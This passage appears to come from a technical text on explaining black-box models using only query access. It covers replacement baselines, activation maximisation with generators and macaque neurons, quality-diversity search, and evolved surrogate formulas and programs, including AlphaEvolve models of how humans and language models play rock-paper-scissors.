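Every method that removes parts of an input compares them with the values that replace them, and different replacement values can reverse the explanation. The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 3 years in the job, and scores 0.31. The table shows the effect of replacing one feature at a time, first with zero and then with the value of a typical applicant, assumed to have an income of 50, a debt of 20 and 8 years in the job. Each entry is the original score minus the score after the replacement, so a positive number means the applicant's own value raised the score relative to the replacement.

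| Feature | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.29 | −0.46 |
| Years in job | +0.11 | −0.24 |
| Debt | −0.52 | +0.23 |

Compared with zeros, income helped most and debt hurt most, but compared with typical values the two switched places. Both columns are correct, because an income of 30 is better than none but worse than usual, and a debt of 12 is worse than none but better than usual. Someone who wants to know why they were refused when others were approved needs the comparison with typical values.

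Zero is a poor stand-in for "missing" because it has a meaning of its own. A debt of zero, for example, counts in a loan applicant's favour. Black has the same problem in images, since painting a black cat's fur black changes nothing and the fur appears not to matter. Grey patches, which LIME uses, don't look like anything in a real photograph, so the network may be reacting to the patches themselves. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes LIME-G, which fills the gaps with generated content that suits the rest of the picture. This looks more natural, but a generator given a fish's head may fill the body back in, which makes the body seem unimportant.

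For text, Hwang and colleagues replace masked words with "the", a neutral word that they argue keeps the input natural. This is doubtful when the mask keeps only 10% of the words, since no real review consists mostly of "the". Deleting whole sentences leaves readable text but can remove the noun that a later "it" refers to. For tables, an investigator can fill in missing values from several real records and average the predictions, using one query per record. Taking all the missing values from the same record avoids some impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 20 years in the job.

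In a search for sufficient parts, one query can check whether a replacement can work: replace every part of the input and see whether the output changes. The loan API refuses an applicant made entirely of zeros, so with zeros the smallest set that preserves our applicant's refusal is the empty set, which explains nothing. The API approves the typical applicant with a score of 0.65, so typical values pass the check. With these as replacements, keeping only our applicant's income of 30 or only the 3 years in the job brings the refusal back, but keeping only the debt of 12 does not.

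## Generating inputs that strongly produce a chosen output

Counterfactuals and masks explain how a model treated an existing input. An investigator can also search for a new input that makes a chosen output as high as possible. Researchers call the result an *exemplar* and the search *activation maximisation*. For example, an exemplar for the class "snorkel" may show that an image model responds to the water rather than the snorkel itself.

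### Why raw pixels give meaningless patterns

The obvious way to search is to change an image's pixels and keep the changes that raise the score. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) did this with two networks, one that classifies handwritten digits and one that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The search started from random noise, mutated pixels independently and used the network's confidence in a class as the fitness. In fewer than 50 generations, every run found images that the digit network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. These images looked like television static to people. The search was less successful on the photograph network, where the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 22%, although for 45 classes it found noise that scored at least 99%.

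A different encoding raised the scores without making the images recognisable. Each candidate was a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour, so one mutation could change the whole picture and create symmetry or repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence of the classifier trained on photographs was 88%. The images contained fragments of their classes, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but people could usually see the connection only after learning the class. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the same encoding to evolve many recognisable pictures, by choosing the images they liked.

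The problem probably arises because a classifier only has to separate the classes in its training data. Stitching may be enough to tell a baseball from everything else there, so the region of possible images the classifier labels "baseball" can extend far beyond real baseballs. If a search rewards only confidence, nothing keeps it near images of real baseballs.

Some of these *fooling images* depend on one network's quirks, and others reflect features that several networks share. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the photograph network from a different random start, the two networks gave the same top label to 64% of the evolved images, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%.

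Retraining with 9,000 fooling images as a separate class cut the median confidence that evolution could reach against the photograph network from 88% to 12%. That drop overstates the benefit. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the new class, so it had learned to detect the encoding's style. Fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference for the digit network.

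The same problem occurs with access to the model's internals. Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images by following gradients, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that unconstrained gradient searches still often produce fine-grained noise like that in adversarial examples.

### Searching a generator's codes

The usual remedy is to search only among inputs that a *generator* can produce. A generator is a model that turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into an image, a text or a table row that resembles its training data. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) combines a generator with an evolution strategy.

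1. Train a generator *G* on data that the classifier's training did not use.
2. Draw 50 random codes, with each number between −5 and 5.
3. Turn each code *z* into an input, query the classifier *f* with it, and compute the squared error from the target output *y*:

$$L(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(G(z))_i-y_i\big)^2 .$$

4. Keep the ten codes with the lowest error. Make two copies of each and move each copy by a random step. If the parent code itself came from a mutation, the new step is 30% of the parent's last step and 70% fresh noise, so successful codes tend to keep moving in the same direction.
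5. Rank the old and new codes together, and repeat until all ten survivors are close enough to the target. Return the best.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes happy, surprised and neutral faces, and the target output is (1, 0, 0). A face with the output (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065. With the target (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same search would look for a face that the classifier scores as equally happy and surprised.

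Barbalau and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicts income from US census records, a network that recognises seven facial expressions, and a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On the facial expressions, they measured how much computation each method needed over 1,000 runs. The gradient method, which they adapted from earlier work, had access to the network's internals.

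| Method | Runs that reached 95% confidence | Average queries | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 |
| Evolution without momentum | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 |
| Evolution with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 |

At the assumed price of $0.001 a call, an exemplar would cost about 26 cents. Keeping five codes instead of ten reduced the average to 167 queries, partly because fewer codes had to reach the threshold. The comparison lacks an important baseline, random draws from the generator. These might also have worked well, since a generator of faces probably produces a happy one fairly often.

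The exemplars for film reviews exposed a clear fault in the classifier, which seems to react to "good" and "bad" and ignore "not". It was right about 85% of test reviews, yet it was over 95% confident that "the film is well paced and it is not that good" was positive and that "the film is not that bad" was negative. Barbalau and colleagues selected these sentences from a larger set, so the examples don't show how common the fault is, but a developer can easily test more sentences of the same kind.

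The choice of generator affected how realistic the faces looked. Barbalau and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by compressing examples into codes and reconstructing them, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The VAE worked when its training data was separate from the classifier's, and the search found surprised faces even when that data contained none. The GAN seemed to need the classifier's own training images, which an outsider seldom has. However, another GAN, trained on celebrity portraits, also gave realistic happy and neutral faces. The researchers judged realism by eye.

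### The same search with neurons

Neuroscientists who study living brains can't obtain gradients either. A neuron's response to the same image also varies, and an experiment ends when the animal stops looking at the screen. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the firing of neurons in macaque monkeys to guide a genetic algorithm. Each generation had 40 synthetic images, each shown to the monkey for a tenth of a second. The fitness was the firing rate of one neuron or a small group. The algorithm kept the ten best image codes and bred 30 new ones, for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 images, in one to three hours.

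Most of the recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Responses to the evolved synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of them.

The images evolved for one neuron looked much the same on different days, with a brown object topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots. When Ponce and colleagues tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images, five of the ten images that it responded to most strongly showed the head and torso of a monkey. At another site, the evolved images resembled an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day.

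They also tested the search on neurons in the primary visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular angles. Researchers can measure those angles independently with striped patterns. The angles in the evolved images correlated with those measurements at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) studied the method in more detail, using units in artificial networks instead of neurons. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 31, and the best of 1.4 million gave 41. The search reached 72 with 10,000 images. These are raw activations. An API that returned only probabilities would probably give values close to 1 for both 41 and 72, leaving little difference to guide the search further.

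The best optimiser depended on the noise and the layer. With exact answers, a genetic algorithm did best in the early layers. Natural evolution strategies and slopes measured by finite differences did better in the late layers, which are closer to what an API returns. With noise like that of real neurons, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as the others in every layer, and finite differences often failed. A genetic algorithm is therefore a reasonable default for an API whose answers vary, and natural evolution strategies are worth trying when the answers are exact.

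### Searching with words

Two recent methods search over descriptions of images instead of latent codes. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures which strongly activate a classifier, but it needs the classifier's weights. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that an API returns.

UNBOX starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the prompt into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class. Code compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and converts the result into an instruction, such as to continue with small changes or to try a different subject. A language model then suggests edits to the prompt, and a second call to the same model applies them. UNBOX also takes the words from successful prompts, generates a picture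 from each word alone, and keeps the five words that score highest.

A search runs for at most 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes just over four hours. It sends only one query per step, plus one for each separate word, so the computing will probably cost more than the API calls.

For ResNet50, a widely used network, the five words often described the scene more than the object. The "snorkel" class responded to water, waves and marine animals, and the "daisy" class to background vegetation. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the "space bar" class responded to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible.

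Carnemolla and colleagues measured how close the words were in meaning to the true class names for 30 ImageNet classes. UNBOX scored 0.64 on ResNet50 and 0.49 on the transformer, while random words scored 0.03. CLIPDissect, which needs the weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 on ResNet50 and 0.27 on the transformer. On another test, which matched the words to real photographs of each class, a second method with access to the model's internals beat UNBOX on both networks.

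These scores are hard to interpret because the model may rely on something other than what the class is named after. A low score can mean that the search failed or that it correctly found "typing" instead of "space bar". The method also misses anything that is hard to put into words. It did badly on howler monkeys, probably because the classifier relies on textures in the foliage around them.

### Keeping a varied set

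A single exemplar can show only part of what a model responds to. Xiao and Kreiman repeated their search from ten random starts and got different images that produced about equally strong responses. In the late layers, images halfway between two of these results produced weaker responses than either, so the search may have found separate peaks.

*Quality-diversity search* looks for many good solutions that differ in specified ways. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into a grid according to properties the investigator chooses, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. At each step it picks one of these stored candidates at random, mutates it, queries the model to score the result, and finds the new candidate's cell. It stores the new candidate there if the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

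For the loan API, the investigator might choose income and debt as the properties and the score as the fitness. A completed search would give these champions, all with 20 years in the job:

| Income (thousands) | Debt below 20 | Debt from 20 to below 40 | Debt from 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Above 30, up to 50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Above 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

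An ordinary search would return only the applicant with an income of 100 and no debt, which might suggest that approval requires a high income. The grid shows that people who earn 30 thousand or less can also get approval, even with a debt of 20. It also shows two combinations of income and debt that are rejected however many years the applicant has been in the job. In a real search, however, a low score may only mean that the algorithm hasn't yet found a better candidate for that cell.

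With images, an investigator could sort exemplars of "dog sled" into a grid by the amount of white in the picture and the number of animals. A high score in a cell with almost no white would show that the model doesn't need snow to give a high "dog sled" score. Code must be able to compute these properties without querying the model, and the grid can't reveal the effect of a property that nobody thought to include. More cells also require more queries.

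Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler version of MAP-Elites that kept one champion image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with no grid of properties. Each query returned a score for every class, so one new image could replace several champions, which reduced the number of queries needed. The images for related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, looked alike within a run but differed between runs, so more than one set of features could produce high scores for lizards. Zhou and colleagues suggest using quality-diversity search to produce explanations suited to different users.

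### Separating the model's response from the generator's habits

An exemplar reflects the generator as well as the model. In some of Ponce and colleagues' images, the same odd patch appeared right of centre, whichever neuron guided the search. It also appeared in simulations without neurons, so it came from the generator. To look for such artefacts, an investigator can run the search for several unrelated outputs and discount whatever appears in all the results.

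It also helps to find out beforehand what the generator can produce, because a feature it can't reproduce may be missing from the exemplars even if the model responds to it. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested how well two generators could reconstruct random photographs. DeePSim, the type of generator used in the earlier neuron experiments, reproduced them fairly faithfully. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, it can combine contours, spots, colours and textures without forming any particular object. The other generator, BigGAN, makes much more realistic pictures but tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

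Changing the generator can have a large effect. Wang and Ponce ran searches on the same neurons with both generators in 154 paired sessions. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the firing rate.

| Brain area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

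Someone using only BigGAN might have concluded that no image strongly excites the neurons in V1. In the inferior temporal cortex, the two generators often produced very different images with a shared detail. At one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve, and both images caused about the same firing rate. The curve is the best candidate for what the site responds to, because it appears in both images. Across all sites, the overlap was real but weak. Maps of the image regions that mattered had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites.

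Real images provide another check. Ponce and colleagues used a separate network to find natural images similar to an evolved one, and the neurons responded more strongly to these than to dissimilar images. For the snorkel class, an investigator could query the API with real photographs of waves without a snorkel and of snorkels on a table. Real photographs are useful because an image generator has learned associations of its own and may add water to any picture of a snorkel.

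Small edits to an exemplar can show which parts contribute to its score and whether the search has reached a peak. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Wang and Ponce changed their final images in small steps along many directions. If the firing rate falls on both sides of the image, the search has reached a peak along that direction, whereas a steady rise one way means that a better image exists nearby. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions with a clear effect showed a peak, compared with 25% after weaker searches.

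One of Barbalau and colleagues' low-income census exemplars was a 28-year-old from Mexico who had left school by sixth grade and worked 19 hours a week, and the researchers suspected that the random forest was biased against Mexicans. But the generator had learned from the same census, in which Mexican birth and little schooling often occur together, so it may have added Mexico because of that correlation. Changing only the country to the United States and querying the forest again would test this with one call. If the prediction stayed the same, the country could still matter for other people, so a fairer test would make the same change to many records with scores near 0.5.

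## Evolving a readable formula, rule set or program that imitates the model

Changing one census record and querying the model again tests how it treats that person. An auditor who wants to describe how the model treats everybody can use a surrogate instead. Methods that evolve surrogates mostly follow the same steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, query the model with each of them, and store the answers.
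2. Evolve candidate formulas, rules or programs, scoring each by its fidelity to the stored answers and by its size.
3. Choose one candidate from the Pareto front, where each larger candidate is more faithful than every smaller one.
4. Test the chosen candidate with fresh queries, because it may fit only the stored answers.

### One neighbourhood or the whole model

A *local* surrogate imitates the model near one input, while a *global* surrogate imitates it everywhere. The two can differ even for a model as simple as the loan API. The rule "approve if income − 2·debt is above 14" matches the API exactly for applicants with 3 years in the job, because those years contribute 6 of the 20 points needed for approval. Among applicants drawn evenly from the full ranges of income, debt and years, it agrees with the API on 88%. The best threshold for this wider group is 0, because the average applicant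 has 10 years in the job. Using it raises agreement to 92%, but the rule then approves our refused applicant. Leaving an input out of a rule amounts to fixing it at one value, and the best value depends on which applicants the rule has to cover.

The choice of queries therefore determines what the surrogate describes. An outsider seldom knows what real applicants look like and may have to sample evenly across the possible inputs, even though many of the resulting profiles describe people who would never apply. A local surrogate reduces this problem because its queries are centred on a real input. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes extracting a local explanation for each record and then merging these into a global one.

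### Formulas as trees

*Genetic programming* applies the steps of a genetic algorithm to formulas and programs. When the aim is a formula that fits data, researchers call it *symbolic regression*. Symbolic regression searches for the form of the formula as well as its coefficients, while ordinary regression fits only the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance.

The search stores each formula as a tree. The five-node tree for income − 2·debt has a minus sign at the top. One branch leads to income and the other to a multiplication sign, which branches into 2 and debt. *Subtree crossover* replaces a random branch of one parent formula with a random branch from another. *Subtree mutation* replaces a branch with a newly generated one. Smaller mutations change a single node or shrink the tree by replacing a branch with a smaller branch from inside it.

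Suppose a candidate approves everyone for whom its formula is above zero. The search takes income − 2·debt and replaces debt with the branch (debt − years) from another parent. The child is income − 2·(debt − years). A mutation then replaces years with (years − 10), which gives

$$\text{income} - 2\cdot\big(\text{debt} - (\text{years} - 10)\big).$$

This multiplies out to income − 2·debt + 2·years − 20, the exact rule inside the API. But the search could easily have discarded the child before the mutation, because the child agrees with the API on only 84% of evenly drawn applicants, against 92% for its shorter parent. It has the right structure but lacks a constant. If the search fitted the best threshold to each candidate before scoring it, the child would have reached 100%. Many newer methods therefore use evolution for the structure of a formula and another optimiser for its constants.

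The table compares the short formula with the full one on five applicants. Ana is the refused applicant from the earlier examples.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years | API | income − 2·debt | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 12 | 3 | refuse (0.31) | 6, approve | −8, refuse |
| Ben | 80 | 20 | 5 | approve (0.95) | 40, approve | 30, approve |
| Chloe | 30 | 12 | 10 | approve (0.65) | 6, approve | 6, approve |
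| Dev | 40 | 35 | 8 | refuse (0.03) | −30, refuse | −34, refuse |
| Eva | 40 | 25 | 18 | approve (0.65) | −10, refuse | 6, approve |

The short formula is wrong about Ana and Eva. No other threshold can fix this, because Ana and Chloe have the same income and debt but get different decisions. Over the whole range of applicants, the search might end with this front:

| Formula (approve if above zero) | Nodes | Agreement with the API |
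|---|---|---|
| −1 (refuse everyone) | 1 | 58% |
| 25 − debt | 3 | 78% |
| income − 2·debt | 5 | 92% |
| income − 2·(debt − (years − 10)) | 9 | 100% |

A search that combines agreement and size in one fitness number must set a penalty for each node. Here the full formula scores higher if the penalty is below about two percentage points of agreement per node, and the short one scores higher if the penalty is slightly above that. A hard limit on size can also exclude the full formula. The prototype of Singh and colleagues allowed fewer than eight nodes, so it could not have returned the exact rule in this form. Keeping the whole front lets the investigator see that the last four nodes add eight points of agreement and decide whether they are worth reading.

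### Surrogates for one prediction

*Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) introduced GPX. GPX samples inputs from a normal distribution centred on the input being explained, queries the model on them, and evolves a population of 100 formulas to match the model's outputs. The experiments used 1,000 sampled inputs per explanation, which would cost $1 at the assumed price of $0.001 per call.

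Ferreira and colleagues compared GPX with LIME's linear formula and an ordinary decision tree, using 20 datasets and three kinds of model: random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. They explained 100 predictions for each combination of dataset and model, or 6,000 in all.

| Method | Average agreement on classes | Average error on numerical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPX | 89.9% | 0.065 |
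| Decision tree | 85.2% | 0.083 |
| LIME | 65.8% | 7.577 |

On numerical predictions, the difference between GPX and the decision tree was not statistically significant. LIME's average on these predictions probably reflects a few huge errors, since the standard deviation was 36.9. All these figures come from the same 1,000 inputs the methods were fitted to. This favours formulas and trees over LIME, because a flexible surrogate can fit accidents of the sample as well as the model's behaviour.

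The formulas themselves need careful reading. For a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, GPX explained one house with

$$\frac{(\text{pupils per teacher})^2\cdot\text{nitric oxide level}}{28.39}$$

and another with a different formula, in which the only shared feature was pupils per teacher. In the formula for the first house, the price rises with crowded classrooms and polluted air, which would be odd behaviour for a model of house prices. A random forest's output moves in steps, so it may have hardly changed near that house. Almost any formula with roughly the right value would then have fitted, whichever way it sloped.

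For a patient in a diabetes dataset, GPX returned

$$158.525 - 67.934\cdot s_6 + \text{bmi},$$

where $s_6$ is a blood measurement and bmi is body mass index. Ferreira and colleagues read this as evidence that lowering the patient's body mass index is relevant to slowing the disease. But scikit-learn, the software library that supplied the data, rescales body mass index so that it varies by only about 0.26 across all patients. In this formula, going from the lowest value to the highest would add about a quarter of a point to a prediction of around 158. A reader can't tell how much a term matters without knowing how widely its input varies.

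*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which evolves queries to cover both decisions and then fits a decision tree to the model's predictions. The original input's path through the tree becomes the explanation, and paths to the opposite decision become counterfactual rules. For Ana, the explanation might be "refuse if income is at most 38 and debt is at least 12", with "approve if income is at least 30 and debt is below 8" as a counterfactual rule. Both rules are exactly right for people with 3 years in the job.

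Evolving the queries is useful when one decision is rare near the input being explained, because GPX's random sample might contain only refusals, and a formula that always refuses would fit it perfectly. The decision tree is also limited because each split compares one feature with a constant. It can only approximate the slanted boundary income − 2·debt = 14 with a staircase, which takes many splits, while a formula describes the boundary in a few symbols.

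### Surrogates for the whole model

In *What's inside the black-box?*, Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019) evolved trees as global surrogates for a complex model. They ranked candidates as NSGA-II does, which produced a Pareto front of trees. Their software then automatically returns the most faithful tree on the front, but because the front trades fidelity against size, that tree is also the largest.

*Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma and Gupta, 2021) evolves if-then rules with a method called MAGIX. The method starts from the model's training data, which outsiders seldom have. For each class, it runs LIME on one record at a time and collects the conditions that pushed the model towards that class, such as an age between 10 and 25. A candidate rule is a string of bits, one per condition, and a genetic algorithm searches for good combinations of conditions.

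The fitness of a rule is the *mutual information* between the rule and the model's predictions, which measures how much knowing whether the rule applies helps in guessing the prediction:

$$\mathrm{MI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\log_2\frac{n_{ab}\,N}{r_a\,c_b}.$$

Here *N* is the number of records, *a* indicates whether the rule applies, and *b* indicates whether the model predicts the rule's class. $n_{ab}$ is the number of records with each combination of *a* and *b*, and $r_a$ and $c_b$ are the row and column totals. MAGIX makes the value negative when the model is less likely to predict the rule's class for records where the rule applies.

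Simpler measures can rank a useless rule above an informative one. Suppose a model approves 1,600 of 2,000 people. One rule for approval covers 600 people, all of whom the model approves. Another covers 1,000 people, of whom the model approves 800. The second rule is useless because 80% is also the approval rate for everybody. Yet its F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right with how many of the approvals it finds, is 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the first rule. Mutual information ranks them correctly, at 0.118 for the first rule and 0 for the second.

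Verma and Gupta measured fidelity on ten datasets, as the share of new records for which the 20 best rules predicted the model's output. Fidelity ranged from 42% to 99.7%, and MAGIX beat four other methods on eight of the ten datasets. More rules helped on some datasets but not on others. Going from 5 to 20 rules raised fidelity from 78% to 95% for a model of Wi-Fi signals, but only from 70% to 72% for a model of forest types.

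The measure put the decision-tree baseline at a disadvantage. It counted a record as wrong if no rule covered it, and a decision tree spreads the records over all its leaves, so 20 leaves cover only part of the data. Verma and Gupta credit this baseline to Evans and colleagues but describe it only as a decision tree trained on the model's predictions. The results are therefore weak evidence about evolved trees.

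Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, need no data at all, because they query the model with uniformly random inputs. They evolve formulas of a fixed shape:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i} g_{ij}(x_j)\Big).$$

Each $g_{ij}$ is a function of a single input, $N_i$ is the set of inputs that enter term *i*, and $g_i$ transforms their sum. This form comes from Andrey Kolmogorov's 1957 proof that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. Abroshan and colleagues restrict those functions to five readable families, such as cubic polynomials, sines and exponentials, so the theorem no longer guarantees an exact match. Crossover swaps whole terms between formulas, and mutation changes a function's family or removes an input. After gradient descent tunes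 a candidate's constants, its score is the squared error plus a penalty for every function used.

On four known functions of two variables, the method's fidelity ranged from 0.90 to 0.996, measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always returns the average. It scored best of five methods on three of the functions, but ordinary symbolic regression did better on the other, sin(*x*₀*x*₁), with 0.988 against 0.962. On models trained to predict the resistance of yachts, the method reached 0.993 for a neural network and 0.967 for a support vector machine. It also predicted the true resistance better than the support vector machine did. That would be an advantage in a replacement for the model, but an explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes, since auditors are often looking for them.

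### Programs rewritten by a language model

Random changes usually break a program, so newer systems have a language model write the changes instead. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes one of these systems, FunSearch, as genetic programming in which a language model does the mutation. FunSearch runs every new program to score it, and so discards the language model's wrong suggestions. It also evolves several populations side by side and occasionally moves good programs between them to maintain variety.

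In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve programs that predict choices. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues applied this method to repeated rock-paper-scissors. They replaced FunSearch with its successor, AlphaEvolve, and rewarded programs for brevity as well as accuracy.

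#### The game and the data

Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Seven bots followed fixed patterns 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last one. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them. Bots can't exploit random play, but a player who works out the bot's pattern can win much more often.

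The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B) each play 20 games against every bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. Every choice was a separate API call with the rules and all earlier rounds in the prompt. At the assumed price, the calls would cost $90 per model, but the real cost was probably much higher because the prompts grew to hundreds of rounds.

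#### How AlphaEvolve built the programs

Each program takes the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the reward and whatever it has stored so far, and returns a probability for each possible next move. The search began with a program that gives every move a probability of one third. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a parent program, some other programs and their scores, and proposed edits to the parent. A program could have up to ten adjustable numbers, which gradient descent fitted to the recorded choices. The fitting needs derivatives of the evolved program but not of the language model that made the choices, so API access is enough.

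A program's fitness then depended on two numbers. One was the *likelihood*, scaled per choice, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the player's actual moves. Random guessing scores 0.333. Wang and colleagues cross-validated the likelihood by fitting the program's adjustable numbers to half of the games, scoring the program on the other half, and then swapping the halves.

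*Halstead effort*, a measure from software engineering, stands for the difficulty of reading a program. If a program contains $N_1$ operators and $N_2$ operands, of which $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are distinct, then

$$E=\underbrace{\frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}}_{\text{difficulty}}\cdot\underbrace{(N_1+N_2)\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2)}_{\text{volume}}.$$

The effort is 12 for income − 2·debt and 59 for income − 2·debt + 2·years − 20. An equivalent of the second formula with nested brackets, income − 2·(debt − (years − 10)), scores 25 if brackets do not count, although many people would find it harder to read. The measure discourages bloated programs, but small differences in it mean little.

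Many programs on the front predicted about equally well, so Wang and colleagues looked at those within 0.005 of the highest likelihood and analysed the one with the lowest Halstead effort. This rule is sensible for any surrogate search because it gives up negligible fidelity for an explanation that is easier to check. They chose the program using the same held-out games that supplied the final scores, so the scores may be slightly optimistic.

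#### Fit and the difference between players

Wang and colleagues compared the best-fitting programs with random play, a model from behavioural game theory that they had extended to track recent moves, and a recurrent neural network. The evolved programs predicted all five kinds of player better than random play and the game-theory model did. Though readable, they also matched the neural network on people and GPT OSS 120B and beat it on the other three language models, probably because the network overfitted. The programs still failed to predict much of the play. The short program for Gemini 2.5 Flash had a likelihood of 0.491, which fell to 0.462 when the researchers multiplied all payoffs by ten and collected new games.

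All the selected programs learn which moves have worked and keep a model of the opponent. They differ in the size of that model.

| Player | Size of the opponent model | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | The same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 3 × 3 | How often each move follows each other move |
| GPT 5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 | How often each move follows each pair of moves |

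A three-number model can't predict a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because the bot plays each move equally often. A 3 × 3 table soon shows that paper follows rock. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 found the bots' patterns sooner than people did and won more often, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed-pattern bots. GPT OSS 120B got worse as games went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents.

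The programs support this less firmly than the table suggests. The human program also records how well each move has scored after each combination of the two players' previous moves. It can use that record to learn to beat the cycling bot without predicting the bot's next move, and people did beat the simplest bots well above chance. The evidence that GPT 5.1 tracks longer patterns than Gemini is weak, because the programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models were almost interchangeable, with likelihoods that differed by at most 0.017 on one another's data. The difference between people and the language models is better supported, since programs evolved for one group predicted the other significantly worse.

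The conditions also differed, which could explain part of the result. The language models were shown every earlier round, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. The human program also describes the average of 411 people, some of whom may have played quite differently.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading the programs as recovered mechanisms and call them "mechanistic hypotheses validated by predictive fit to data". They also checked that the main ideas were not peculiar to the selected programs. Nearly all the programs on the fronts for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the value of moves, and most of those that fitted well modelled the opponent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs under a prompt to act as an expert in game theory and reinforcement learning, where both ideas are standard, so their frequency is partly evidence about its training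 data. Wang and colleagues suggest examining the language models' internal states, which an API does not expose, to find out whether the models compute anything like these tables.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) both cite Castro and colleagues and extend the approach. The second applies it to reasoning instead of games.

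### How a surrogate with a good score can mislead

#### The average can hide a region where the surrogate is always wrong

The rule "approve if income − 2·debt is above 0" agrees with the loan API on 92% of applicants. But it approves everyone with less than 5 years in their job whose income exceeds twice their debt by less than 10 thousand, and the API refuses them all. They make up 2% of applicants, so correcting these errors would raise overall agreement only to 94%. If young people tend to have short job histories, an auditor using the rule could miss that the lender turns many of them away.

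Singh and colleagues found a similar gap in a program that explained one prediction about hospital readmission. The program was almost correct, but it did not check whether the patient was alive.

Verma and Gupta demonstrated the problem on a larger scale by testing their rules on altered data. For a model that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, 20 rules agreed with the model on 97% of real records. When they drew each feature separately, keeping its usual frequencies but breaking the links between features, agreement fell to 72%. When they made every value of a feature equally likely, it fell to 31%. Many of the invented mushrooms could not exist, so the drop may not matter to someone who needs to explain only real cases. But it suggests the rules partly described the mushroom data instead of the model.

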